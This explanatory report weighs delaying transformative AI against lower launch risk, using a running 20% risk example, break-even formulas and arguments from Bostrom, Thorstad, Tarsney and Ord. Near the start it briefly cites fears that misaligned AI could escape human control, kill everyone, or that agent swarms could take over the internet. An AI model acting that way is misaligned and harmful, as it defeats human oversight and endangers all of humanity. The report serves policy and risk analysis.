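# Speeding up transformative AI or making it go well: how to weigh timing against the quality of the outcome

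## What is being decided, and the terms needed to decide it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition covers any AI design that has such effects, as does the one in the essay *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. The most powerful form would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Such systems might cure most diseases and make the world much richer, but they might also escape human control and kill everyone. People therefore have to decide how long they would delay the benefits for better odds of a good outcome.

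This became a live policy question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs, to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He argued that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and if they used that time to advance alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). According to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

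Amodei is right only if the measures he proposes postpone the dangerous moment, the risk falls during the time gained, and that reduction is worth more than what people lose by waiting. The opposite policy makes sense if the risk is already small, if waiting does little to reduce it, if people would lose a great deal by going a year without the benefits, or if a less careful rival would build transformative AI first. None of these conditions is obviously true, and someone can accept one side's facts but favor the other side's policy because they care about different people.

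AI changes a lot in a year. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, whereas they now write most of the code at the big AI companies. In the September essay he added that progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI now helps to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. That timeline is one executive's fear rather than a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, an extra year would double the time left to prepare.

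### A launch with a 20% risk

In this report, the launch is the moment when people put transformative AI into full use. Treating it as a single date makes timing easier to reason about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concedes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that there may never be such a moment and that a long run of advances and partial deployments is more likely, but he expects the structure of the problem to carry over to that messier case. That seems reasonable for the basic trade-off between waiting and risk. It is less certain where gradual release itself teaches people how to live with AI, because a model with a single launch leaves out that learning.

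Launch risk is the probability that the launch ends in existential catastrophe if it happens on a given date. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a billion people might not qualify if civilisation recovered. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown might qualify even if most people survived its founding.

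As a running example, suppose that launching today would carry a 20% risk and that the risk falls by 10% of its current value each year. After *t* years, it is 20% × 0.9^*t*.

| Years of waiting | Launch risk | Fall if people wait one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0 percentage points |
| 1 | 18% | 1.8 points |
| 5 | about 11.8% | 1.2 points |
| 10 | about 7% | 0.7 points |

The risk halves roughly every six and a half years, so each further year lowers it by fewer percentage points than the one before. The difference between percent and percentage points will matter later. A fall from 20% to 18% is a 10% reduction in relative terms, but it lowers the chance of disaster by only two percentage points.

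Both numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either quantity. The 10% is the rate that Binder (2021) picked in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* to get a feel for his equations. In Bostrom's basic model, launch risk also falls by a fixed fraction each year. The 20% is one of seven starting levels, from 1% to 99%, for which Bostrom works out results.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build the systems. He is right, and the example is consistent with his point if the downward slope is read as the result of researchers finding flaws, engineers fixing them, and governments learning what to demand. If nobody did any of this work for a year, the risk would stay at 20%.

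### Four choices that people confuse

"Slowing down AI" can mean several different things, and an argument for one of them may be no argument for the others.

The simplest change is to move the launch date. In the example, moving it from today to five years from now lowers the risk from 20% to about 11.8% and postpones every benefit by five years. Philosophers use "advancement" for a change that makes everything in humanity's future happen earlier by the same amount, like a train that leaves an hour early and reaches every station an hour early. A delay is the reverse. Advancement doesn't change where humanity ends up, so it differs from what the philosopher Nick Beckstead called a trajectory change. An entry on EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarises his 2013 scheme, in which efforts to improve the world can speed up development, change its trajectory,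 or bring ordinary short-run benefits such as curing a child's blindness. The entry also reports the view that "where we end up" matters more than "how fast we get there". Postponing the launch in the example is both a delay and a trajectory change, because it also lowers the risk.

Delaying one activity in AI development can delay transformative AI by much less time. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives estimates from modelling by his group, the AI Futures Project. In that modelling, delaying a pretraining run (the long first stage in which an AI model learns from huge amounts of data) by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new AI model for AI research delays the full automation of that research by a median of about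 two months. The distributions around these medians are wide, and Lifland thinks the modelling slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. Still, the gap between six weeks and three days is large enough that the stated length of a proposed delay is a poor guide to how much later transformative AI would arrive.

A second choice is the stage at which to pause. Bostrom splits the time before launch into the years until a system is capable enough to launch and any deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. Suppose one world takes five years to build the system and launches it at once, while another builds it in three years and then spends two years testing it. Both launch on the same date, but the second has had two years to study the actual system, so its launch risk may be a good deal lower. The difference in stage also explains why Amodei stayed out of the 2023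 call for a pause but asked for a slowdown three years later. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, recounts that the 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei objects that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. Pausing also risks an overhang, a buildup of unused computing power or know-how that allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

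People can also change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which is called differential technological development. In AI, the protective technology might be a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its operators. If it arrives before models capable of serious deception, launching those models is safer, even if the launch date doesn't change.

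The last choice is to spend more on safety without changing the date. In the example, if extra researchers and money raised the yearly fall in risk from 10% to 15%, the risk after five years would be about 8.9% instead of 11.8%. At the old pace it would take about 7.7 years to get that low, so the extra spending would lower the risk as much as 2.7 more years of delay. Whether more spending would have this effect is an empirical question. The calculation only shows that "more safety" and "more time" are separate goods, and that an argument for the first does not by itself support the second.

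### What waiting can cost, and to whom

Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease can have a bypass operation now and risk dying on the table, or put it off and face a small chance each day of a fatal heart attack. Waiting may help, because a more skilful surgeon could become available. Launch risk corresponds to the risk of the operation, and the background hazard, the yearly chance of loss while waiting, corresponds to the daily danger of the untreated disease.

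The analogy explains why avoiding a risky launch is also dangerous. It also rests on an assumption about whose interests count, because it treats humanity as many patients, each of whom would lose the rest of their own life by dying. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing.

How much that matters depends on one's moral view. On the total view, all lives count equally, including those of possible future people whose existence depends on our choices. On the person-affecting view, choices matter because of how they affect particular people, here mainly those already alive. For example, if a couple could have a happy child, the total view counts the child's happiness as a reason to have the child. A person-affecting view does not, because nobody misses out if the couple decide against it. The parents' own wishes count on both views. Bostrom's 2026 paper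 takes the person-affecting view and sets the total view aside, though he notes that his 2003 work showed how even very long delays could be best on the total view if they lower existential risk.

The background hazard depends on which view we take. For people alive today, it is mainly the chance of dying, which Bostrom sets at 2.5% a year, corresponding to an average of 40 remaining years of life. On the total view, it is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than the launch, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, because an individual death does not end the human future. Binder's illustrative figure for extinction is 0.1% a year. The first hazard is 25 times the second, and much of the disagreement about delay comes from that difference.

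The background hazard is a state risk, one that accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example that an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Launch risk is a transition risk (the "step risk" of the title), which people incur once, when they go through a change. Someone living in a house with faulty wiring faces a state risk every night. Rewiring the house carries a transition risk, since the electrician might make a mistake, but it ends the nightly danger if it succeeds. Andy Fitch, interviewing the philosopher Toby Ord, described state risks as dangers to address as fast as possible and transition risks as dangers to manage as sustainably as possible.

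That gloss is useful but too simple, because a transition risk is a reason to wait only if the risk falls with time. A launch might become more dangerous if an overhang built up. Transformative AI also involves both kinds of risk. The launch is itself dangerous, but Binder points out that a successful one could protect people against bioweapons, nuclear weapons and hostile AI systems. A delay that makes the launch safer therefore also prolongs exposure to those other dangers.

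Outcome quality means how good the long-run future is, which includes both whether humanity survives and how well things go if it does. Humanity could survive the launch of transformative AI and share its benefits widely, or survive it under rulers whom nobody can remove. The second case would involve lock-in, which means that values, institutions or control over the future become fixed for a very long time. If people used extra time before the launch to decide how to govern AI, it might also improve the odds that surviving leads to a good future, but extra time might instead worsen those odds.

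Some people value a benefit less merely because it comes later, as when someone prefers a week's holiday this summer to eight days next summer. The discount rate is the percentage by which they value it less for each year of delay. Bostrom's models count the chance of dying before the benefit arrives separately, because including it in the discount rate too would count it twice.

### The test

A delay is worthwhile if the expected gain from lower launch risk and a better outcome exceeds the expected loss from waiting. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a 10% chance of winning £100 counts as £10.

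The break-even risk reduction turns this into a number. It is the fall in launch risk, in percentage points, that a delay must bring to be worth its cost. To find it, treat catastrophe as worth nothing and all good outcomes as equally good. Let *p* be the launch risk today, and let *c* be the share of a good outcome's value that the delay uses up, after allowing for whatever is good about the waiting years themselves. Launching now is worth 1 − *p* of a good outcome. Launching later, with the risk lower by *d*, is worth (1 − *p* + *d*) × (1 − *c*). Setting the two equal gives

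*d* = (1 − *p*) × *c* / (1 − *c*).

Suppose waiting a year reduces the value of a good outcome by 1%. With a 20% launch risk, the break-even reduction in risk is about 0.8 percentage points. The first year of waiting in the running example lowers the risk by two points, so the delay is worthwhile. If waiting instead reduces the value by 3%, with the same launch risk and safety progress, the break-even reduction rises to about 2.5 points and the delay is no longer worthwhile. The 1% and 3% figures are invented.

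The formula also shows that the more dangerous a launch is, the less a delay has to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose the launch risk is 50% and a year's delay loses 1% of the value of a good outcome. The delay then has to lower the risk by only about half a percentage point, because the postponed benefits would have arrived only if the launch had gone well.

Binder's model leaves out differences in value between good futures, which could change the answer. If waiting a year made the good outcomes 1% better, say through fairer institutions, that would almost exactly offset a 1% loss from the delay, and the delay would need almost no reduction in launch risk to justify it. The model also leaves out futures of vast suffering, which might be worse than extinction. If a bad launch could lead to one, valuing catastrophe at zero understates the value of each point of reduced risk.

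The same test applies to speeding up. In the example, bringing a launch forward from next year to today adds two points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if having the benefits a year earlier outweighs that added risk. A delay that passes the test is better than launching now, but it may not be the best option. If more money for safety research could remove the same two points of risk without moving the date, that would be better than delaying.

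## Counting the cost of delay when every future life matters

On the total view, the loss from a delay includes the lives of everyone who would have existed in the lost time, as well as the cures and comforts that living people miss. Bostrom tried to count those lives in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He concluded that the count is an argument for safety, though it looks at first like an overwhelming argument for speed.

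### How many lives a second of delay might cost

Bostrom imagines people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to contain about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation could build a planet-sized computer powered by a star, and he adopts an estimate of 10^42 operations per second for such a computer. Simulating a human mind would take about 10^17 operations per second or fewer. One star could therefore sustain 10^25 simulated minds at a time, and the supercluster could sustain 10^38. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 10^29 fewer lives.

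Some people doubt that simulated minds would have experiences at all, so Bostrom repeats the calculation with biological humans. If 10^10 of them could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23, and each second of delay would mean over 10^13 fewer future lives, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. The inputs are guesses, but different guesses can give a similar total. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney allows only 300 million people per star in his cautious scenario but counts 200 trillion stars in the supercluster. That gives 6 × 10^22 people, close to Bostrom's total.

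If a second is worth that much, bringing settlement forward by one day would gain more than 10^18 lives, which is more than almost anything else people do could achieve. That would give a utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total of well-being, a strong reason to speed up technology. But a launch that ended in extinction would lose all the lives the future could have held, while a day's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of them.

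### One percentage point for ten million years

Suppose that a good future would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the total value, while lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point saves, in expectation, a hundredth. A hundredth of a billion years is ten million years, so people should accept a delay of up to that length to gain the one point. Bostrom thinks in billions of years because galaxies last that long, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

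The break-even formula gives a similar answer. If a year's delay loses a billionth of the value of a good outcome and the launch risk is 20%, the delay has to lower that risk by about 0.8 parts in a billion to break even. In the running example, the first year of waiting lowers it by two percentage points, 25 million times the required amount.

The number of lives per second cancels out of this calculation. If the future held a thousand times as many people, a year of delay would mean a thousand times as many lives lost, but so would each point of risk. The exchange rate between delay and risk is therefore the same whether we accept 10^29 lives per second or 10^13. It depends on how long the delay is compared with the future.

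The calculation assumes that the future ends on a fixed date, for instance when the stars burn out. If a later start also meant a later end, a delay might not lose any value. The calculation also assumes that nothing else can destroy humanity during the wait, which is false over ten million years. The exchange rate therefore measures only the value lost through delay, and is not a recommendation to wait that long.

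It doesn't favor delay as such either, because it makes the direct loss from waiting a year so small that the decision depends almost entirely on whether waiting raises or lowers the total risk. If a year's delay raised that risk by one in a hundred million, perhaps because a more reckless developer took the lead, launching now would be better. Bostrom advised utilitarians to minimize existential risk, which could sometimes mean hurrying.

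### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Waiting also reduces the number of galaxies people can ever reach, because space is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. A spacecraft heading for a distant galaxy may never arrive, just as an ant walking along a rubber band never reaches the end if the band stretches fast enough.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how quickly galaxies move beyond our reach. His "affectable universe" is everything that a signal sent from Earth today could ever reach. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. We lose about three of those galaxies every year, or thousands of stars every second, but that is only about one part in five billion of the volume. It would take 50 million years to lose 1% and a billion years to lose about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group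 would remain within reach.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects a "grand strategy of haste" as a response to such losses, because the share lost each year is so small. He estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves humanity's chance of reaching the launch of its first intergalactic spacecraft by just one part in five billion. An equally small improvement in the spacecraft's speed, or in what people do in each galaxy, would also be enough.

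If each year of delay loses one part in five billion to receding galaxies, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 50 million years. Bostrom's calculation also counts the lost time. If the future lasts a billion years, the two losses add up to about 1.2 parts in a billion for each year of delay, and a percentage point justifies a little over eight million years. If civilisation could last for trillions of years, the lost time would hardly matter and nearly all the loss would come from the receding galaxies. So however long the future might be, a percentage point can't justify much more than 50 million years of delay.

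Bostrom's figures may also exaggerate how much people lose while starlight goes unused. Ord points out that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, whereas dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7% of the matter's mass as light. If people learned to use such energy sources, the starlight they had missed would be a trivial fraction of the energy available to them. All these cosmological figures assume that the standard model of the universe is right about its accelerating expansion, and Ord warns that the limits may not hold if it isn't.

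### Counting later lives for less

The exchange rate falls sharply if later benefits count for less merely because they come later. With a discount rate of 1% a year, delaying every benefit by a year lowers the value of the whole future by about 1%, however long that future is. At that rate, an endless future is worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted years.

This is the 1% loss from the earlier break-even example, so a year's delay has to remove about 0.8 percentage points of risk, and the first year of waiting is still worthwhile. But the best policy is now to launch after eight years, when another year of safety work would no longer reduce risk enough to make up for the loss. With a discount rate above 2.5%, even the first year of waiting isn't worthwhile. Economists usually apply rates of several percent a year to things like climate damage, as the philosopher David Thorstad notes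 in *High risk, low reward* (2023), so the choice of discount rate alone could determine whether any delay is justified.

Economists have some sound reasons for discounting future benefits. If people will be richer in future, an extra pound will do them less good, and a benefit that might never arrive is worth less than a certain one. Neither reason shows that a person's well-being matters less because of when they live. Giving it less weight on that basis is called pure time preference, and many philosophers reject it because they can't see why a date should affect how much someone's suffering matters. Suppose a company buries toxic waste that will leak in a thousand years and kill 20,000 people. With a pure time preference of 1% a year, those deaths together count for slightly less than one death today, although each victim would lose as much as a victim now.

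Some defenders of pure time preference reply that treating all generations equally would demand too much. If the many generations to come count in full, a tiny but permanent improvement could oblige people today to give up almost everything they have. Others appeal to partiality. Parents may put their own children before strangers, so perhaps the living may put their grandchildren's generation before people who will live thousands of years from now. Thorstad mentions that Harry Lloyd and Andreas Mogensen have recently used pure time preference, or something close to it, to resist giving the far future so much weight.

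The worry about sacrifice is serious, but we could meet it by limiting how much morality can demand, without claiming that later deaths matter less. Partiality may justify some extra concern for people close to us, but it is harder to see why it would justify a steady discount of 1% a year. At that rate, someone born in the year 5000 would matter about 21,000 times as much as someone born in 6000, though we have no real ties to either. Accepting the discount also means giving up the total view as defined here, because lives would no longer count equally.

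Discounting for uncertainty doesn't have this problem. If civilisation has a 1% chance of ending each year, later benefits should count for less because they may never happen, much as they would under a 1% discount rate. Thorstad uses this to challenge the importance of reducing existential risk while accepting that all lives count equally.

### If every century is equally dangerous

Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same probability of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)^2, and so on. Adding up the expected value of all future centuries gives

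*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)^2 + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The whole future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't change the risk in later centuries. Their chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If they survive, they get this century's value, *v*, plus the value of everything after it, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

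*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Removing all of this century's risk (*f* = 1) is worth exactly one century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. A higher risk means that people avert more danger, but the future they save is likely to be shorter, and these two effects cancel out.

Removing one percentage point of existential risk this century is worth less if the risk in every century is higher. It is worth five years of value if every century carries a 20% risk, but 50 years if every century carries a 2% risk. This is awkward for people who argue that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important because the risk is so high.

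Thorstad also lets the value of a century grow over time. If the risk is 20% in every century, an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth half the present century's value if value grows linearly, and about 60 times the present century's value if it grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space in every direction. If value doesn't grow, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century for ever is worth only five-ninths of a century. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that correcting three common errors puts the value of reducing existential risk well below the leading estimates.

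Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He doesn't ask when to launch transformative AI, but the same test works with his assumptions. Suppose a background risk of 20% per century continues both before and after a successful launch. A good future would then last about 450 years on average, and a year's delay would lose about 0.22% of its value. That delay breaks even if it reduces launch risk by about 0.18 percentage points, so a reduction of one full point justifies about five and a half years of delay instead of ten million. In the running example, the first year of waiting reduces the risk by two points, so it is still easily worthwhile. If Thorstad is right, the total view no longer justifies astronomically long delays for small reductions in risk, but a short delay can still be worthwhile if it makes the launch much safer.

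### Whether the danger could end

The usual reply is that risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" when it becomes able to destroy itself before it learns to control its new powers. If it gets through, the risk may fall to a low level and stay there. Surviving this century would then give humanity a chance at a very long future.

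Thorstad calculates how much this reply could achieve. The table below shows how much cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth, measured in centuries of present value, if each perilous century carries a 20% risk.

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

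Putting survival first makes sense only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance on every day of a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

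Bostrom's billion-year future requires the risk to fall to about one in ten million per century, which is two million times lower than 20%. Past experience can't show that this will happen, because people have had the means to destroy themselves for less than a century. We would need evidence of a mechanism that could keep human-made dangers under control, including those from technologies nobody has invented yet, and that mechanism would have to start working soon and never stop.

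The mechanisms Thorstad examines don't look strong enough. Political unity would lead the world's leaders to care about everyone's survival, not only their own citizens', but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so survival would become at most 20 times as important to their leaders. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at one in 10,000 over the next century, against one in six for existential risk overall. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but they are many millennia in the future. Thorstad also doubts an economic argument that richer societies will pay to make themselves safe. And Tarsney observes that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of the risks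 that worry us now, so solving today's dangers may do little to lower the total risk.

Thorstad sets aside AI, the mechanism that matters most here. Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing every existential risk. If so, a successful launch could end the time of perils. To believe this, we would need reasons to think that AI systems could block dangerous technologies faster than people could invent them, and that the systems would keep their goals through every later upgrade, but nobody has shown either.

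But the reply matters even if it is improbable. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that a successful launch leads to a billion safe years. Each percentage point of launch risk is then still worth about 100,000 years of delay in expected value. For it to be worth only a few years, someone would have to be extremely confident that the danger will never end. Thorstad's arguments don't justify that much confidence, because they show only that the case for lasting safety is weak, not that lasting safety is nearly impossible.

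### Predicting effects over thousands of years

Another objection is that nobody can know what their actions will do in the distant future. Tarsney presents it as a challenge to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance within about five years, though he notes that it stayed above chance. He also argues that tiny differences in complex systems can have enormous effects later, and that it is hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the results of their actions even a few centuries ahead.

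Survival is easier to predict than most things because extinction is permanent. We can know that extinction this century would affect the year 100,000 without forecasting that year's politics. But the difference between surviving this century and going extinct could still fade over time, because humanity might survive now and destroy itself later, or another intelligent species might take our place if we went extinct. Tarsney gives all such events a single constant yearly rate. The higher this rate, the faster the expected benefit of today's safety work fades, just as it would with a higher discount rate.

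He then compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programs in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. For preventing extinction, he makes deliberately unfavorable assumptions: if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labor, so it would raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10^-14.

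Even so, preventing extinction does more good if people eventually spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light and the yearly rate of nullifying events is below 0.000135 (about one in 7,400). If people never leave the solar system, the rate has to be below about one in 83 million. These limits depend heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and a future civilisation confined to the solar system produced 100 times as much value as today's, a rate of up to 0.006 a year (about one in 167) would be low enough.

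Tarsney uses his rates to compare charities, but they also apply to timing. At a rate of 0.000135 a year, the benefit of avoiding extinction lasts about 7,400 years on average. If value stays constant over that period, a percentage point of risk is worth about 74 years of delay. This is a tiny fraction of Bostrom's ten million years, but still far more than the running example needs. Uncertainty about the near future is a bigger problem. Nobody can estimate a delay's effect on launch risk to within one part in a billion, and even the direction of the effect may be unclear. Passing the total view's test by a few parts in a billion is therefore not a meaningful reason to delay.

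### Letting tiny probabilities decide

Tarsney's results change when he allows for uncertainty about his numbers. Much of the expected value then comes from unlikely futures in which enormous populations fill space and almost nothing ever goes wrong. He concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some reasonable views about the world it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

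Philosophers call it fanaticism when a tiny chance of an enormous payoff decides what you should do. Imagine that a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to create 10^40 happy lives by magic in return. You don't believe him, but if you maximise expected value and give his promise any fixed probability above zero, he can always promise enough lives that you should hand over the wallet. Most people would conclude that they shouldn't reason like this.

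However, ignoring small probabilities can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a government ignores every probability below one in a million. Engineers offer it a thousand safety measures, each of which would lower the risk of extinction by one in two million. The government judges them one at a time, treats each as worthless, and rejects them all. Together they would have lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points, which in a world of eight billion people means four million fewer expected deaths, even if we ignore future generations.

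Deciding when to launch transformative AI also differs from deciding where to give $1 million in how much the choice can change the risk. A single donor may change it by only 2 × 10^-14, but in the running example a year's delay changes it by two percentage points. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can still think a two-point change matters.

The size of the future could still lead to fanaticism, since billions of good years may be very unlikely. We can see how much depends on those years by counting nothing beyond a certain horizon. The table does this for the running example, treating every year up to the horizon as equally valuable and ignoring other dangers.

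| Years of good future counted | Break-even reduction for the first year of delay | Best time to launch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.8 percentage points | after 7 years |
| 1,000 | about 0.08 points | after 29 years |
| 1 million | about 0.00008 points | after 94 years |
| 1 billion | about 0.00000008 points | after 160 years |

Making the future ten times as long adds only about 22 years to the best wait, because the launch risk halves every six and a half years and there is soon little left to remove. The first year of waiting is worthwhile for anyone who counts more than 41 years of good future. So in this example, people can ignore the astronomical numbers and still want to wait several years.

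Whether delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose a year's delay lowered the risk by only 0.01 percentage points. Someone who counts a thousand years of good future should then launch at once, while someone who counts a million should wait. In this case, the decision depends on how much weight a vast but uncertain future deserves.

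## Checking whether earlier progress makes the future better at all

Bostrom's count of the years lost to delay assumes that humanity's future ends on a fixed date. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord works out the value of earlier progress both if that is true and if the end comes earlier along with everything else.

He draws a curve whose height is the value humanity produces each year. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, with no discount for later years. For a classical utilitarian, the height is that year's happiness minus its suffering, but someone who also values knowledge or art can include those. If the future lasts *T* years and an average year is worth *a*, the total is *a* × *T*.

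### Four ways to change the curve

An advancement moves the curve to the left, so humanity reaches every level of value *y* years earlier. A speed-up squeezes the curve sideways, so humanity passes through every later stage *s* times as fast. With a 1% speed-up (*s* = 1.01), people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. The lead from a speed-up therefore keeps growing, while the lead from an advancement stays at *y* years.

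A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount, *g*, in every year. Saving a species from extinction could be a gain if the species' value is proportional to how long it survives. An enhancement multiplies the height of the whole curve by *m*. Better moral values might do this if they guided everyone who lived later.

Let *n* be the value of a present year and *e* the value of a year at the end of humanity's future. The table shows how much each change adds to the total.

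| Change | If the end date is fixed | If the end moves too |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | (*e* − *n*) × *y* | −*n* × *y* |
| Speed-up | (*e* − *a*) × (1 − 1/*s*) × *T* | −*a* × (1 − 1/*s*) × *T* |
| Gain | *g* × *T* | same, because timing doesn't change |
| Enhancement | (*m* − 1) × *a* × *T* | same, because timing doesn't change |

The formulas for advancements and for speed-ups with a fixed end are approximations that work for small changes. If a speed-up also brings the end forward, humanity goes through the same history in less time. With a 1% speed-up, a million-year future would end about 9,900 years early and lose about 1% of its value.

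A change has these lasting effects only if it wouldn't have happened later anyway. If a scientist makes a discovery that someone else would have made ten years later, the direct benefit lasts only ten years. Many apparent speed-ups fail this test. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so if one group hadn't invented it, others probably would have. That group made it happen earlier, which is an advancement. The phonetic alphabet is a better candidate for a true speed-up, because people invented it only once.

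The same goes for AI. Transformative AI might speed up everything that comes after it, but if several companies and countries are likely to build it eventually, the first to succeed only makes that speed-up start earlier.

### What an advancement adds and what it skips

To see where the advancement formulas come from, suppose that all progress moves forward by one year. Let A be the value of the coming year, and B the value of all the years after it until humanity's original end date. Let C be the value of one more year after that date, if humanity survived to have it.

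Without the advancement, humanity gets A + B. With it, people start at the level they would have reached a year from now, so they skip A and get B a year early. If the end date is fixed, they have a year left over and also get C. The change is therefore

(B + C) − (A + B) = C − A.

C is roughly the value of a final year, *e*, and A is roughly the value of a present year, *n*, so each year of advancement is worth *e* − *n*. B cancels out, even though it contains almost the whole future. The value of an advancement therefore doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts, unless a longer future also reaches a higher value per year.

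If the end also comes a year earlier, people never get C. They get B instead of A + B, so they lose A, one year at the present level.

Suppose that the future lasts five years, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that a sixth year would be worth 6. The total is 15. If progress comes a year earlier and the end date stays the same, the total is 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20, a gain of five. If the end also comes a year earlier, the total is 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14, a loss of one, even though each of the four remaining years is better than it would have been.

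The loss becomes a benefit if the present year has negative value. Someone who thinks the suffering of factory-farmed animals outweighs everything good in human life today should be glad to skip a year of that suffering, provided that progress will eventually end factory farming.

Delays have the opposite effect to speedups. If the end date is fixed, delaying everything by a year replaces the final year with another year like this one. If the end also comes a year later, people get an extra year like this one and lose nothing.

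### Why evidence of past progress doesn't settle the question

Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), uses this result against a common economic argument. Progress in science, technology and values has tended to make people's lives longer, freer and richer. The argument is that if a burst of faster progress put us a year ahead, people would generally be better off from then on.

That would be true if the future never ended, because there would always be another year to bring forward. Ord compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which the organiser pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and which seems to work as long as new money keeps arriving. If humanity's future is finite, bringing everything forward can mean losing a year at the end.

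Whether earlier progress makes the future better depends on what ends humanity. An asteroid impact, a supervolcano or the sun burning out would happen at the same time however advanced we were. A nuclear war or another disaster of our own making might come sooner if the technology behind it came sooner. Ord says the same of a civilisation that uses up its resources too early or slowly declines through bureaucracy and decadence.

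Ord argues that historians can show how much progress has improved lives without learning whether it also brings our extinction closer. He doesn't claim that progress is bad or that stagnation would be better. Someone could avoid the problem by valuing benefits more merely because they come sooner, but Ord finds that troubling because the case for progress would then depend on caring less about the people who lose out at the end.

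Progress could make up for this by helping us survive natural disasters, but there is little natural risk to remove. Ord cites fossil evidence that this risk is below one in 1,000 per century, while progress itself seems to have created greater dangers.

Others argue that the world is more stable when the economy grows steadily at 3–5% a year. This may be true, but it supports faster growth only when growth is below that range. It might justify raising growth from 2%, for example, but not from 5%.

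### How likely a fixed end has to be

Ord suggests a more promising way to rescue the case for progress. Nobody knows how humanity will end, but the possible gain from an advancement may be much larger than the possible loss. Let *q* be the probability that the end date is fixed. A one-year advancement always skips a present year, worth *n*, and with probability *q* it adds a final year, worth *e*. The expected change is

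*q* × *e* − *n*,

which is positive if *q* is greater than *n*/*e*. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, the advancement breaks even when a fixed end has a 10% probability. If they are only twice as good, that probability has to be 50%.

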